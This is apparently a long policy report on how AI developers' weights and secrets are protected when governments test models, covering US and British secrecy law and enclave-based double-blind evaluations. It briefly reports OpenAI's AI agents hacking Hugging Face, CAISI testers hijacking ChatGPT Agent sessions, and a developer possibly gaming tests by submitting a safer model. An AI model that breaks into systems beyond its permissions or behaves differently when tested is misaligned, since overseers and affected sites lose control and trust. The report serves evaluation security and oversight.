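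Other companies have proved a breach and recovered little. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government published a summary of a company's technology in a trade publication. The court found that this broke an implied promise of secrecy, but the company couldn't prove any damages. D'Andrea Brothers, a food company, had a CRADA with the Army and accused the Marine Corps of publicly criticizing it. The government argued that it couldn't owe damages under an agreement without payment, but the court rejected this, according to Crowell's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). That ruling could help AI developers, whose agreements with CAISI may not involve payment either. After a trial, however, Judge Firestone decided in *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013) that the company would have lost its money anyway, and awarded only costs.

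A developer must also show that the government was a party to the promise. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. USA*, Judge Wheeler considered a claim for about $50 million over microwire, a glass-coated metal thread thinner than a hair. The company had a CRADA and several confidentiality agreements. The government denied breaching any contract to which it was a party, and in *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States* the parties disputed whether the two people who signed the confidentiality agreements had authority to bind the government. An AI company that sends its model to a contractor-run laboratory could face the same argument, because the person who signs there usually works for the contractor.

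Copyright offers a narrower claim if an agency keeps copies it shouldn't have. The software company 4DD licensed a program to the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which were allowed only one backup copy. 4DD won nearly $12.7 million for infringement, but Mealey's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Copyright Judgment Against U.S. Government* (2026) reported that an appeals court vacated the award in July 2026 because the trial judge had valued the software with too much hindsight. A developer could make a similar claim over copied source code. It is less clear that copyright protects model weights, since a training process, rather than a human author, produces them.

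### Taking property

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data that had cost it more than $23 million to produce. Under a 1978 change to the pesticide law, the EPA could publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

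The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would keep them confidential, so publishing that data could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew that the EPA might publish it. Nor did it have a claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law guaranteed neither confidentiality nor disclosure.

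Monsanto argued that, before 1972, the Trade Secrets Act protected its expectation that its data would stay confidential. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Act punishes officials for unauthorized disclosures but doesn't guarantee confidentiality to the companies that supply data. An AI developer that relied on the Act alone would also lack that guarantee.

A company with a good takings claim still can't use it to stop the disclosure. The Supreme Court overturned an order that had blocked the EPA from using Monsanto's data and told the company to seek compensation under the Tucker Act instead. The claim also covers only authorized government acts. If the NSA kept a developer's model for its own operations after promising not to, the developer might have a case. If a tester secretly sells the weights, the government hasn't taken anything for public use, and the developer needs another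 legal theory.

### Careless and wrongful disclosure

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when a government employee, acting within the scope of the job, does something for which a private person would be liable under state law. A company must first file a claim with the agency and can't recover punitive damages. The Act also excludes claims based on discretionary decisions, which stops courts from using these lawsuits to review government policy.

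Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals overcame that exception. In 2000 the company won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a thyroid drug. The FDA then posted documents from the company's application on its website for several months. The company said they contained its trade secrets. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that choosing what to publish was discretionary. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the appeals court in Washington reversed this part of the ruling because federal law forbade the FDA to disclose trade secrets, which left its employees no discretion. The court allowed the company's claim to proceed but didn't decide whether the FDA was liable.

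The same reasoning should apply to a NIST employee who uploads a developer's safeguard design to a public website by mistake. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't punish the employee for an unknowing disclosure, but it would help the developer sue.

Like the Trade Secrets Act, this law has a gap for contractors. Its definition of a federal agency excludes them, so the United States isn't liable for mistakes by a contractor's staff unless federal employees were also at fault. Staff assigned on detail do count as federal employees for these claims.

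### Suing a contractor

Since 2016, the owner of a trade secret has been able to sue in federal court anyone who discloses it in breach of a duty to keep it secret. The owner can ask the court to forbid further use and to award it compensation for its losses and the wrongdoer's profits. If the wrongdoer acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to profit, as prosecutors do under the criminal law on trade secret theft.

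The statute doesn't create a claim against "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity". The law firm KKC's page *18 U.S.C. § 1833*, which reproduces the text, explains that governments need some flexibility to obtain information for legitimate purposes. A developer can't use the statute to stop CAISI from examining a model it has lawfully received. Nor can a developer use the statute to get damages from the United States for an unlawful leak, because Congress hasn't consented to such suits.

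A private contractor has no immunity of its own, but it can share some of the government's protection while it follows lawful instructions. A developer would therefore probably lose if it sued a laboratory for running tests that CAISI had requested. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), though, the Supreme Court held that a contractor loses that protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. A leak in breach of a secrecy clause would be an example.

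Contractors that belong to a state are harder to sue. The exception for lawful government activity covers the states, which also have constitutional immunity from most suits in federal court. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a man sued the university for breaking a promise to employ him at another federal laboratory it ran. The Supreme Court held that the university was immune, even though the Energy Department had agreed to pay any damages. A developer might still be able to sue such a contractor in state court, but it should check this before sending its files.

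The statute also protects whistleblowers. A tester who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, can't be held liable for it under any trade secret law. Employers have to mention this protection in confidentiality agreements with their staff, including contractors and consultants. They can't collect the extra damages or legal fees from anyone whose agreement leaves it out.

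### The same leak by an employee and by a contractor

Suppose a tester on a CAISSI project emails a friend at a rival AI company a document explaining how another developer's classifiers work and how the developer trained them. She asks for nothing in return, and the rival company copies the design.

If the tester is a NIST employee, she has probably broken both the Trade Secrets Act and the law on trade secret theft. If she works for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under contract, only the theft law applies. If prosecutors can prove that she meant the rival to benefit at the developer's expense, the difference hardly matters, because the theft law's heavier penalty is available in both cases.

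The developer can sue the tester in either case, though she probably can't pay much. The developer's best target is the rival, which has money, and a court can order it to stop using the design. That claim doesn't depend on who employed the tester, but the developer has to prove that the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the document was stolen.

The developer's legal claims depend on who employs the tester who disclosed the information. If a NIST employee disclosed it as a favor to a friend, a tort claim against the United States would probably fail, because the favor wasn't part of the employee's job. That leaves a contract claim, which requires a binding promise of secrecy in the developer's agreement with CAISI. If the tester works for an FFRDC, the developer can sue the FFRDC if the two have an NDA. The developer may also be able to sue the United States if CAISI promised to take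 responsibility for its contractors.

| | NIST employee | FFRDC employee under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Up to one year in prison | Doesn't apply |
| Law on trade secret theft | Up to ten years | Up to ten years |
| Suing the tester | Yes, with little prospect of payment | Yes, with little prospect of payment |
| Suing the rival | Yes, including for an order to stop | Yes, including for an order to stop |
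| Suing the tester's employer for breach of contract | Only if CAISSI's agreement is binding | Only if the FFRDC signed an NDA with the developer or named it as a beneficiary |
| Suing the United States in tort | Probably not for this leak, but possible for a mistake at work | No, unless federal employees were also at fault |

The two cases differ much more when the tester leaks to a journalist instead of a rival, because probably only the NIST employee has committed a crime. The developer has no rival to sue, and the First Amendment generally protects a news organization that publishes truthful information of public importance if it did nothing illegal to get it. The developer's main hope of compensation is therefore the tester's employer. The developer can collect from the FFRDC under an NDA, but if the tester works for NIST, it has to rely on an agreement with CAISI that may not be binding.

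Criminal law protects developers more against leaks by government employees than by contractors, but only through one rarely used misdemeanor, which matters mainly when the leaker has no economic motive. Civil law protects them more against leaks by contractors only if the contractor has signed the right documents and can afford to pay. An FFRDC that depends on government funding might have few assets of its own, and its NDA might cap what it owes. The United States can always pay, so a developer with a binding agreement from CAISI may be better off when the leaker is an employee.

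A developer might ask CAISI to accept liability for leaks by anyone it brings into a test, in which case it would matter much less who employs the tester. Officials would have trouble agreeing to unlimited liability, because federal law forbids agencies to promise payments that Congress hasn't funded. They might be able to agree to a fixed cap, but CAISI's small budget would keep it far below the value of a leading model's weights.

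## Testing a model without handing it over

CAISSI couldn't compensate a developer for the loss of a leading model's weights, so developers have good reason to make sure testers never hold a copy. The simplest way is to keep the model on the developer's own servers and let testers send it questions. But the developer can then read those questions, including any the testers need to keep secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_D$ be the information that the developer wants to hide and $R_D$ the information it needs from the tester, with $P_T$ and $R_T$ the same for the tester. The problem arises when

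$$P_D \cap R_T \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_T \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. It's easy to see what testers need, since they can learn more from a model's internals than from its answers. A developer has no real need to read the questions. It does need to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits and storing its material safely, and the easiest way to find out is to watch what they type.

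Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that knows the details of a test to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening.

Questions can also leak into a model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to log a tester's prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the tester could verify this. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind researchers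 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. They may be right, but testers have to rely on the developer's assurance.

### Four places to run a test

Most outside tests run on the developer's servers. The testers never get near the weights, and the developer can see everything they send.

Testers can also work at the developer's office, which suits material the developer won't send out. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that investigators from METR spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board that the agents had shared.

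Apollo Research, another evaluator, suggests letting outsiders study sensitive training records on machines that the developer controls, with a tight limit on how fast data can leave. This limit protects model weights well because the files are so big. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to copy at 10 kilobytes per second, while a page of text would take less than a second. The limit does little to protect short documents, and it can't stop visitors from sharing what they remember.

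An agency can run its own copy of the model on a closed government network, where the developer does not see the test questions. The people who run the network and any tester with enough access could copy the weights. The high-security storage in the White House's August framework may work like this. These systems need constant upkeep. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its own tests of frontier models and the work that remained.

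Developers rarely give evaluators unencrypted weights just to keep test questions confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for that purpose. They say that some evaluators get the weights for other high-stakes tests, but mostly those with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

With a hardware enclave, the model and the questions meet on a machine that should reveal neither to the other side.

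| Where the test runs | Who could copy the weights, apart from the developer's staff | Who can see the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Nobody | The testers and the developer |
| Room at the developer's office | A tester who gets past the developer's controls | The testers and usually the developer |
| Closed government network | The people who run the network, and perhaps the testers | The testers and their agency |
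| Hardware enclave | Nobody, unless the enclave fails | The testers, unless the enclave fails |

An enclave is useful because it protects the questions as well as the weights, which might persuade an agency with classified questions not to demand a copy of the model. It is no safer for the weights than the developer's own servers.

### How an enclave test works

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. A processor with an enclave encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the processor creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The computer's operator can switch the machine off but can't read the encrypted memory.

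Before the test, the two sides agree on the code the enclave will run. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same commands, so both can write and try out their programs. They then review each other's code to make sure it won't send anything out.

The review is difficult because the code may be secret. A developer's code for running a model shows how the model is built, and a tester's code may show how it grades answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data over a network. The tester can't read the developer's hidden code but knows that it can't send out the test questions.

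Next, the hardware attests to the code. As each layer of software loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each side also sends a new random number for the chip to include in its report, so that no one can reuse an old report.

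A matching fingerprint is useful only if both sides know which software produced it. Ideally, each side builds the software from public source code and gets the same fingerprint.

Each side now releases its key. In the protocol that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe, the enclave creates a public key $pk$ and a secret key $sk$ that never leaves it. The signed report includes $pk$, so the developer knows that the key belongs to the enclave it has just checked. The developer then computes

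$$(k, c) = \text{Encapsulate}(pk), \qquad C = \text{Encrypt}(k, M)$$

where $M$ is the model, $k$ is a new key for locking it, $c$ is a sealed copy of $k$ and $C$ is the locked model. It sends $c$ and $C$ to the enclave, which uses $sk$ to open $c$, recover $k$ and unlock the model. Anyone who intercepts the two files has nothing useful without $sk$. The tester sends its questions the same way. If the fingerprints are wrong, both sides simply keep their keys.

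Once both have approved the code, the test runs. The enclave sends the results to whichever side they chose beforehand, then shuts down.

Even approved results can reveal secrets, so the developer has to review the outputs as carefully as the code. A score from 0 to 100 reveals almost nothing about how a model works, but full lists of logits would reveal the model's width, even if they came out of an enclave.

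### What both sides have to trust

With an enclave, the developer and tester mostly have to trust the companies that make the hardware instead of each other. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a thief could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. A test on a large model normally involves two chip makers, NVIDIA for the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model and either Intel or AMD for the main processor.

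Both sides must also trust some software they can't inspect. The code at the lowest level of the processor is secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that this code is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one victim. But a mistake in any layer of software, or an operating system that lets an administrator log in remotely, could still create a vulnerability.

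One argument for the protection is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. That is less reassuring if the cloud company also owns the model, because it then has a stake in the test.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which result to believe. This makes the score more trustworthy but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking into any one enclave is enough to expose the confidential material.

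### The 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues believe this was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for evaluating AI across two organizations (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

The trial put no secrets at risk because it used a public model and dataset in place of confidential ones. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, instead of one of its own. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD CPU and an H100 GPU. Each side used PySyft, OpenMined's software, to submit code and approve the other's.

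*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a test that kept the model's weights hidden from UK AISI and the questions hidden from Anthropic. However, Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, and UK AISI's researcher could see the model's whole architecture. If the test had used a real unreleased model, seeing the architecture would have revealed a trade secret.

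The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call together. They spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds waiting for the files to arrive, the test to run and the results to come back, and the rest writing, checking and approving the code. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation. In a real test, both sides would have something to lose and would probably check the code much more slowly, so neither figure is a good guide to how long it would take.

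### The 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind put a proprietary model into an enclave in summer 2026, in a pilot with OpenMined, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage. Google DeepMind announced the pilot on August 27, and the partners released a joint technical paper the same day.

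The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest and fastest of its family. Its weights were secret, but customers had been using the model since 2025, so this was not pre-release access. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI used a selection from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

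The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google supplied the weights, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them.

The partners published the method but no score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures, so outsiders know the test worked but not how well the model performed. The technical paper gives no price or running time, and its figure of under 5% for the slowdown from encryption comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than the pilot. Trask, Messing and colleagues think computing is no longer the main difficulty, because the legal agreements and code review take people much more time.

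The pilot also fell short of its own design. Google would have had to rewrite much of the model's code to use only public software, and the team decided this was too much work. AVERI went ahead knowing that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system that Google's enclave uses, because each build includes private signing keys. A Google service also signed and checked the attestation report.

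Google therefore owned the model, the machine and the service that verified the machine. This gave it more opportunity to read AVERI's prompts than the design is supposed to allow. That may be acceptable for a safety benchmark, but an agency with classified questions would want someone else to host the enclave. Google would then have to send its weights to a government data center or a competitor's cloud and rely on the encryption to protect them there.

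Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model in an enclave, with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that both 2026 tests protected real confidential assets on each side, unlike the 2024 trial.

### What an enclave costs

The best published figures come from Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, though it used much weaker hardware. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use a GPU, and compressed the model to four bits per parameter to make it fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested knowledge, summarizing and resistance to toxic requests, and compared the prototype with three setups that had no enclave.

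| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores | Same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave made the processor only about 10% slower, but it roughly doubled the price because Amazon's system needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU was a much bigger handicap. At these prices, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure seems to compare the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

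For a test with 1,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each, the enclave would take about 75 hours and cost $29, while the GPU would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents. A government agency could easily afford $29 and could probably wait three days. Compression would be a bigger problem for an agency that wants to know the most a model can do, because the compressed model in the enclave scored lower on the knowledge test than the uncompressed version on the GPU.

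Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead of enclaves with GPUs to be as low as fivefold, which is still far higher than NVIDIA's figure of 5%. A running time from the Gemini pilot would have helped show which figure is more accurate.

Their system also ties each score to fingerprints of the model, test code and questions. A customer could later check that the model answering their prompts is the one the auditor tested. This would make it harder for a developer to submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the model, since nobody can work backward from them to the weights.

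### CAISSI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI is studying the same technology. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as research into testing AI when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

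The announcement doesn't name a developer or model. One use it suggests is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, which is very different from testing an unreleased model for hacking skills. The CRADA statute's secrecy rules cover what the government obtains from the other party to the agreement, in this case OpenMined, so a developer whose model CAISSI tested with OpenMined's software would still need its own agreement.

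### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves protect better against other software than against someone who can open the machine. Researchers published physical attacks on enclave hardware in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues cite work from that year on memory aliasing, which makes a processor treat two memory addresses as one, so that an attacker can interfere with data the enclave is supposed to protect. Earlier attacks inferred secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could forge attestations for a machine that offered no protection.

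Chip makers can fix some weaknesses with new low-level software, but flaws in the physical design are harder to fix. The attestation report includes the software's version, so a developer can refuse to send its weights to a machine that hasn't been updated.

Because of these attacks, it matters who holds the machine. In Google's own data center, a physical attack would threaten AVERI's prompts but not the weights, which Google already has. In a government building, it would threaten the weights, but an agency insider would need specialist skills to extract them. That is still much safer than a closed network, where an administrator could copy a file. A data center that belongs to neither side, with guards and cameras, would probably be safest.

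Commercial services show that an enclave isn't enough by itself. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anybody used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A prompt can also leak before it reaches the enclave, so this doesn't prove that the hardware failed.

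Big companies are nonetheless adopting the technology. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference, which uses enclaves to hide customers' prompts from the company running the model. Google Cloud uses enclaves with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute. This investment should help testers, because they need enclaves that can hold much larger models than the pilots used. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to move to encrypted clusters of many machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues noted in 2024 that clusters bring a new risk, because an observer might learn about a model from the timing of messages between its GPUs.

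### Tests that don't fit in an enclave

Both 2026 tests used a fixed set of prompts, the kind of testing that suits enclaves best. Much of the most useful government testing is less predictable. When UK AISI attacked ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for example, it had to adapt to safeguards that OpenAI changed between rounds. In principle, the two sides could approve a simple chat program once and let the tester type anything into it. But each new tool or safeguard would change the code and might require another review, and reviews are already the slowest part of the process.

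AI agents are harder still, because they use browsers, files and other programs. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking ChatGPT Agent, and took control of users' sessions in about half of their attempts. To repeat this test in an enclave, OpenAI would have to put the whole product and an imitation of the websites it visits inside, because code that can reach the real internet could also send the weights there.

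Secrecy also hinders cooperation. After METR tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, though they think giving testers more access could make up for some of the lost help. Testers who find a jailbreak also normally want the developer to see and fix it. Keeping test questions completely secret is most useful for benchmarks that an agency plans to reuse.

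To inspect a model's internals, a tester can write a program that examines activations inside the enclave and returns a summary. But researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen the numbers, and they learn more about the model from every set of raw numbers that leaves the enclave. OpenMined's researchers hope to let testers run experiments on internals without seeing the architecture, but the 2024 trial didn't include this. For now, a room at the developer's office is probably better for exploratory work.

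Cryptographers have other ways to test a model without seeing it. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May that covered several of these, including zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Schnabl and colleagues say that applying such proofs to AI models is orders of magnitude slower than using enclaves. A simpler alternative is a neutral organization that both sides trust with their secrets. It would need no new technology, but the developer would again have to ask who employs the staff and what happens if they disclose those secrets.

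### Whether the tester's employer still matters

In an enclave test, civil servants, FFRDC researchers and visiting academics are all unable to copy the weights, so the developer doesn't need to worry that the Trade Secrets Act covers only the civil servants. Testers also can't copy the weights when the model stays on the developer's servers, so a developer that worries only about its weights can get this protection today by keeping them there.

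Enclaves make more difference when an agency won't type its questions into a company's interface. Without an enclave, the developer might have to put its weights on a government network and trust everyone who runs it, including any contractor staff. An enclave reduces the people it has to trust to a few chip makers and whoever guards the machine. This is much safer than relying on an NDA or the threat of a one-year prison sentence, because no court could recover leaked weights and no contractor could pay for the loss.

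But testers still have to learn something about the model for the test to be useful. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers to prompts about dangerous weapons. If the model had been a helpful-only version of a more capable model, those answers might have been hazardous. The testers would also have known that the model existed, how good it was and where it was weak. An enclave can't stop them from telling a friend or a journalist this, so it still matters whether the Trade Secrets Act or an NDA binds them.

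The two sides could reduce what testers learn by having another AI model grade the answers inside the enclave and releasing only the scores. The testers would then have little to leak. But they couldn't check whether the grader had made mistakes, and they might miss strange behavior that a person would notice at once.

An enclave doesn't protect the other things that developers share, such as safety documents, training records and conversations with engineers, because people have to read or hear these to use them.

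Testing in an enclave also creates new work in which mistakes can do serious damage. The developer has to review the agency's code before approving it, and the agency has to check the developer's. If the agency hosts the enclave, it must also keep the machine physically secure. The main danger in this work is carelessness, which the Trade Secrets Act doesn't punish. A contract can make a contractor liable for carelessness, so for this work a developer might be better protected by a contractor with a good NDA and enough money to pay damages than by a civil servant.

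## How Britain and the European Union bind staff and outside experts

Britain's main secrecy law covers both civil servants and contractor staff, and the European Union's AI Act gives officials and outside experts the same duty of confidentiality. The US Trade Secrets Act, by contrast, covers civil servants but not most contractor staff. The British and EU rules still leave gaps in developers' protection.

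### Britain's Official Secrets Act

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* makes it a crime for a "Crown servant or government contractor" to disclose certain kinds of official information without authority. Crown servants include ministers, civil servants, police officers and members of the armed forces. A government contractor is anyone else who provides goods or services for a minister or one of these public services, or whose job is to help provide them. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a university researcher who tests models for it under contract has the same basic duty under the Act as a civil servant who works there.

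The British law carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison, twice that of the Trade Secrets Act, and it clearly covers people who have left government work. A civil servant or contractor who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document can go to prison for up to three months, as can a contractor who ignores an official instruction to return one.

But the Act protects far less information than the American one. A 1911 law had made it a crime to leak almost any official information. Parliament replaced it in 1989 with a law that covers only security and intelligence, defense, international relations, confidential information from other governments, material that could lead to crime, and the results of official surveillance. It doesn't list trade secrets. For most of these categories, the leak must also be "damaging". The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) explains that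 civil servants and contractors generally commit an offense only if they harm the national interest.

### Whether a model's details would qualify

The crime category probably fits AI testing best. It covers information whose disclosure results in an offense, or would be likely to, and prosecutors don't have to prove any other damage. A working jailbreak that helps people write malware could easily meet this test, but a plan of the developer's training data almost certainly wouldn't.

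| What the tester leaks | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Password to a helpful-only model | Probably, if criminals would be likely to use it |
| Unfixed jailbreak for hacking or biological weapons | Probably, for the same reason |
| Weights of a model with strong hacking skills | Probably, for the same reason |
| Training methods | Probably not, unless another category applies |
| Launch date | Almost certainly not |

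The intelligence category could cover more of a developer's material because it includes any information the intelligence services hold. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies. If those agencies received a developer's safeguard designs, the category might cover the designs, but a leak would be a crime only if it damaged the agencies' work or was likely to.

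The Act's category for other governments' information can cover a jailbreak that CAISSI gives UK AISI in confidence, but not the same jailbreak supplied directly by Anthropic, because Anthropic isn't a state. In both cases a prosecutor could still try to rely on the crime category.

The Act therefore protects the public from dangerous leaks much better than it protects a company from its competitors. A developer also can't prosecute without the consent of the Attorney General or, for the crime category, the Director of Public Prosecutions.

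### Trade secrets and the law of confidence

A newer law, the National Security Act 2023, protects trade secrets, but only from foreign powers. Section 2, *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*, applies to anyone, regardless of employer, and carries up to 14 years in prison. It covers copying or keeping a secret without permission as well as disclosing it, which closes one of the gaps in the Trade Secrets Act. The secret needs only potential commercial value, and the owner need not have protected it, as long as people could reasonably expect it to be protected.

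The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) lists the offense as one of three that now deal with espionage. It applies only if the "foreign power condition" is met, which broadly means that the offender must be acting for a foreign government or intending to benefit one. It would cover a tester who copied model weights for a Chinese state laboratory, but not one who sold them to a private start-up in London with no government backing.

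England has no general crime of stealing trade secrets that would cover that second case. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court ruled that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance hadn't stolen the information in it, because information isn't property that can be stolen. Prosecutors might be able to charge the tester with fraud or computer misuse instead, depending on how he got the weights.

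Civil law is more helpful because English courts can hold someone to a duty of confidence even if they never signed an NDA. Under the test in *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969), the information must be confidential, and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that made this clear and then used or disclosed it without permission. A tester who sees an unreleased model inside a government office could hardly deny knowing that it was secret.

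This duty applies to both civil servants and contractor staff, and it can protect a launch date as well as a trade secret. It also forbids misuse, so a tester couldn't lawfully build a product from a developer's methods. An NDA is still useful because it can settle arguments about what was confidential, but a missing signature matters less than it might in the United States.

### Public requests for UK AISI's records

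Two exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 matter most to developers. Section 41 covers information that a public body received from someone else, if the supplier could sue for breach of confidence over its release. This section has no separate public interest test, although a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach had occurred. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but officials must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

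Section 43 is better suited to protecting test results than the American Exemption 4. If UK AISI discovers a jailbreak itself, section 41 doesn't apply, because nobody supplied the information. But section 43 might still protect the jailbreak, whoever found it, because publishing it could harm the developer's business. Officials could also use the national security exemption.

The British law also covers records that another organization holds on a public body's behalf. A contractor's test logs will usually count, and the requester doesn't have to show that the agency controls them, as an American court might require. This makes the logs easier to request, but the same exemptions apply.

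The government has been reluctant to confirm even which models it has. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He gave the same answer in March to a question about xAI's Grok, also published on Parallel Parliament. Developers often announce this access themselves, so the policy protects some facts that aren't secret, but it lets the companies choose when to reveal them.

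### UK AISI's staff and its agreements

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. According to The Star, many took large pay cuts to join, and some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Duties that last after the job ends are therefore important to developers. At least some posts require security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. Clearance helps screen out people who might betray secrets, but even an honest tester who leaves to work for a developer may still remember how a competitor's safeguards work.

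Financial interests are another concern. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair and an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake in the company after joining the institute. The UK government has published a list of his other interests, including his partnership in the investment firm Plural. It says he and the department's most senior civil servant agreed on measures to manage possible conflicts.

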